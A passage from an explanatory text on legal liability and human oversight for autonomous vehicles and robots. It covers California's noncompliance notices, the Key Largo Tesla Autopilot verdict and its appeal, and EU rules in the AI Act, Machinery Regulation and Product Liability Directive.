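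California's solution, in force since 1 July 2026, is a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", in which a police officer records what the car did, when and where, and its registration number. Volný reports that the manufacturer must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 if someone could have been hurt. Officials count the notices when deciding whether a company may keep its permit, though a notice is not a fine or a finding of guilt. They can also bar the company's cars from an area.

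Popular Science quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who calls this "an indirect mechanism to enforcement". Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley compares it to the way regulators treat power plants, which may lose their permits if they pollute too much. The comparison suits a fleet, because an illegal U-turn by one Waymo may reveal a fault in every car that runs the same software, whereas one by a human driver suggests little about other drivers. A fine of a few hundred dollars would also mean nothing to Alphabet. But withdrawing a permit is a drastic step that officials may hesitate to take over a moderate number of offences, and until they do, the company faces no penalty for them.

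### The Key Largo verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged near Key Largo, Florida. When he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured (Insurance Journal, 2026). Autopilot only assisted the driver, who was supposed to keep watching the road, so McGee was both supervisor and operator, and in law he was the driver.

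McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial, so Tesla was the only defendant. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67 per cent responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The damages are easier to follow as a calculation:

| | Full loss, as the jury valued it | Tesla's 33 per cent |
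|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| **Total against Tesla** | | **About $243 million** |

The plaintiffs argued that the car had three design faults: Autopilot operated on a road it was unsuited to, the car checked only that the driver's hands were on the wheel and not that he was paying attention, and its emergency braking ignored objects outside its lane. In asking the judge to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted. It stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. It also warned that verdicts like this one would discourage manufacturers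 from adding safety features.

McGee's admission shows that the crash would not have happened without his conduct, but Tesla's conduct may still have mattered. A carmaker can design for drivers who look away, just as it designs for drivers who crash. Tesla's better argument is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator. He was doing part of the driving himself, which makes the case less typical of accidents with automation.

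In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief in July urging the judges to throw out the verdict. Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the victims' side answered that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November, according to his *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, and the appeal remained undecided.

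Punitive damages make up much of the award, but Tesla argues that Florida law allows none in this case, and that even if it did, they could not exceed three times the compensation. That cap would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

The jury had to divide fault into shares that added up to 100 per cent, because the shares determined what Tesla owed. Tesla's 33 per cent is therefore not a measurement of its moral responsibility. On Chockler and Halpern's definition, McGee and Tesla would both have a degree of responsibility of 1 if a better design would have prevented the crash. The punitive damages are closer to a judgement of blame. By Tesla's own account of Florida law, they require clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for human life, equivalent to manslaughter. The jury gave Tesla the smaller share of the fault but still found its conduct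 bad enough to punish. These findings are consistent, since a party can contribute less to an accident and still behave disgracefully.

### Duties in the European Union

Three EU laws bear on the makers and users of robots, and each starts from a different kind of control.

The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. A deployer, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital suspects that using the system as instructed may be dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the provider.

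These duties resemble the conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and colleagues, but the law divides them between two organisations. The provider supplies the information and the means to intervene, and the deployer supplies a person who is able and free to use them. The duties do not apply to many of the robots discussed so far, because the Act excludes military systems, leaves cars mostly to their own approval rules, and classes many robots as less than high-risk. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

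The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots that move around. It describes a supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery as someone who monitors it from a distance and not continuously. The maker has to meet these requirements where supervision is relevant to the machine:

- The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of where the machine is, how it is moving and what it is doing.
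- The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, including ones that are about to happen.
- The supervisor may only stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area, directly or through a camera.
- The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is off.

This would be a real improvement for the hospital's site supervisor, who saw the robot only as a moving dot. A maker could no longer sell a robot that needs supervision with a screen that makes supervision impossible. But the regulation does not limit how many robots one person may supervise. Forty accurate video feeds could be as hard to follow as forty dots. Workplace safety rules govern whether the hospital may give one person that many.

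The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, including software. Like the older European rules, it makes the manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect, even without proof that it was at fault. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. Now this defence fails if the defect comes from something still under the manufacturer's control, such as a software update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control if it can supply updates.

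This matches the control that a robot's maker has. If a robot in a European hospital started cutting corners after an update, its maker could not defend itself by pointing out that the version it originally sold had kept to its lane. A court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so the behaviour that Matthias thought nobody could answer for may count as a defect. The court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove.

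Under the directive, unlike in the Florida case, a maker's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else's carelessness contributed to the harm. If a crash like the one at Key Largo happened in Europe and a court found the car defective, the maker would owe the victims their whole loss, not a third of it, and could then try to recover part of the money from the driver. If the driver could not pay, the maker would bear that loss instead of the victims. European courts would probably value the victims' loss at much less than $129 million, and the directive provides no punitive damages.

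### What remains undecided about blame

Liability without fault and compulsory insurance work because victims can be paid without anyone first deciding who was to blame. This is mostly good for the visitor with the broken ankle, but she may never find out what went wrong. Her lawyers settle with an insurer, the insurer settles with the maker, and the terms may be confidential. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a maker to disclose evidence such as test results, but these are not the explanation that Kiener thinks she is owed, and none of the liability rules described here requires anyone to give her one in person.

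The criminal law has a different gap. A driver in Britain who kills a pedestrian through an ordinary lapse of attention can go to prison for causing death by careless driving. Suppose Priya's authorised car kills the pedestrian because a team of engineers made an equally ordinary mistake. Priya is immune. The self-driving entity may lose its authorisation or pay a penalty. The Act makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information, but these engineers did neither. Corporate manslaughter requires a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. The pedestrian's family might reasonably ask why the same degree of carelessness is a crime in a driver and only a regulatory matter in a company.

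One argument against imprisoning engineers for honest mistakes is that prison does little to prevent them and may teach engineers to write less down. That is a serious concern because investigators depend on candid records. But if this argument about incentives is sound, it may also apply to drivers whose attention lapses for a second. Legislators have not explained why they accept it for engineers but not for drivers.

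The British Act gives little weight to whose preferences the car followed. If Viktor's car were authorised and he chose its aggressive driving style from the menu, he would keep his immunity when it passed a cyclist too closely, because he was not driving and had not tampered with the car. The self-driving entity would have to explain why it offered the style. This is a sensible way to make companies remove dangerous settings, but it ignores that Viktor knowingly chose to put cyclists at greater risk.

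How much attention a court may demand from a supervisor is also unsettled. London's safety drivers will presumably have to meet the ordinary standard of a careful and competent driver. That standard was developed for people who steer, and steering helps keep them alert. A judge could apply it unchanged and convict someone who noticed a cyclist a second late after watching the car drive itself faultlessly for three hours. Another judge could ask how quickly a careful and competent supervisor would have noticed the cyclist, and hear evidence from psychologists about how long people can stay attentive. The Tempe case did not settle the question because Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what she could reasonably have been expected to do.
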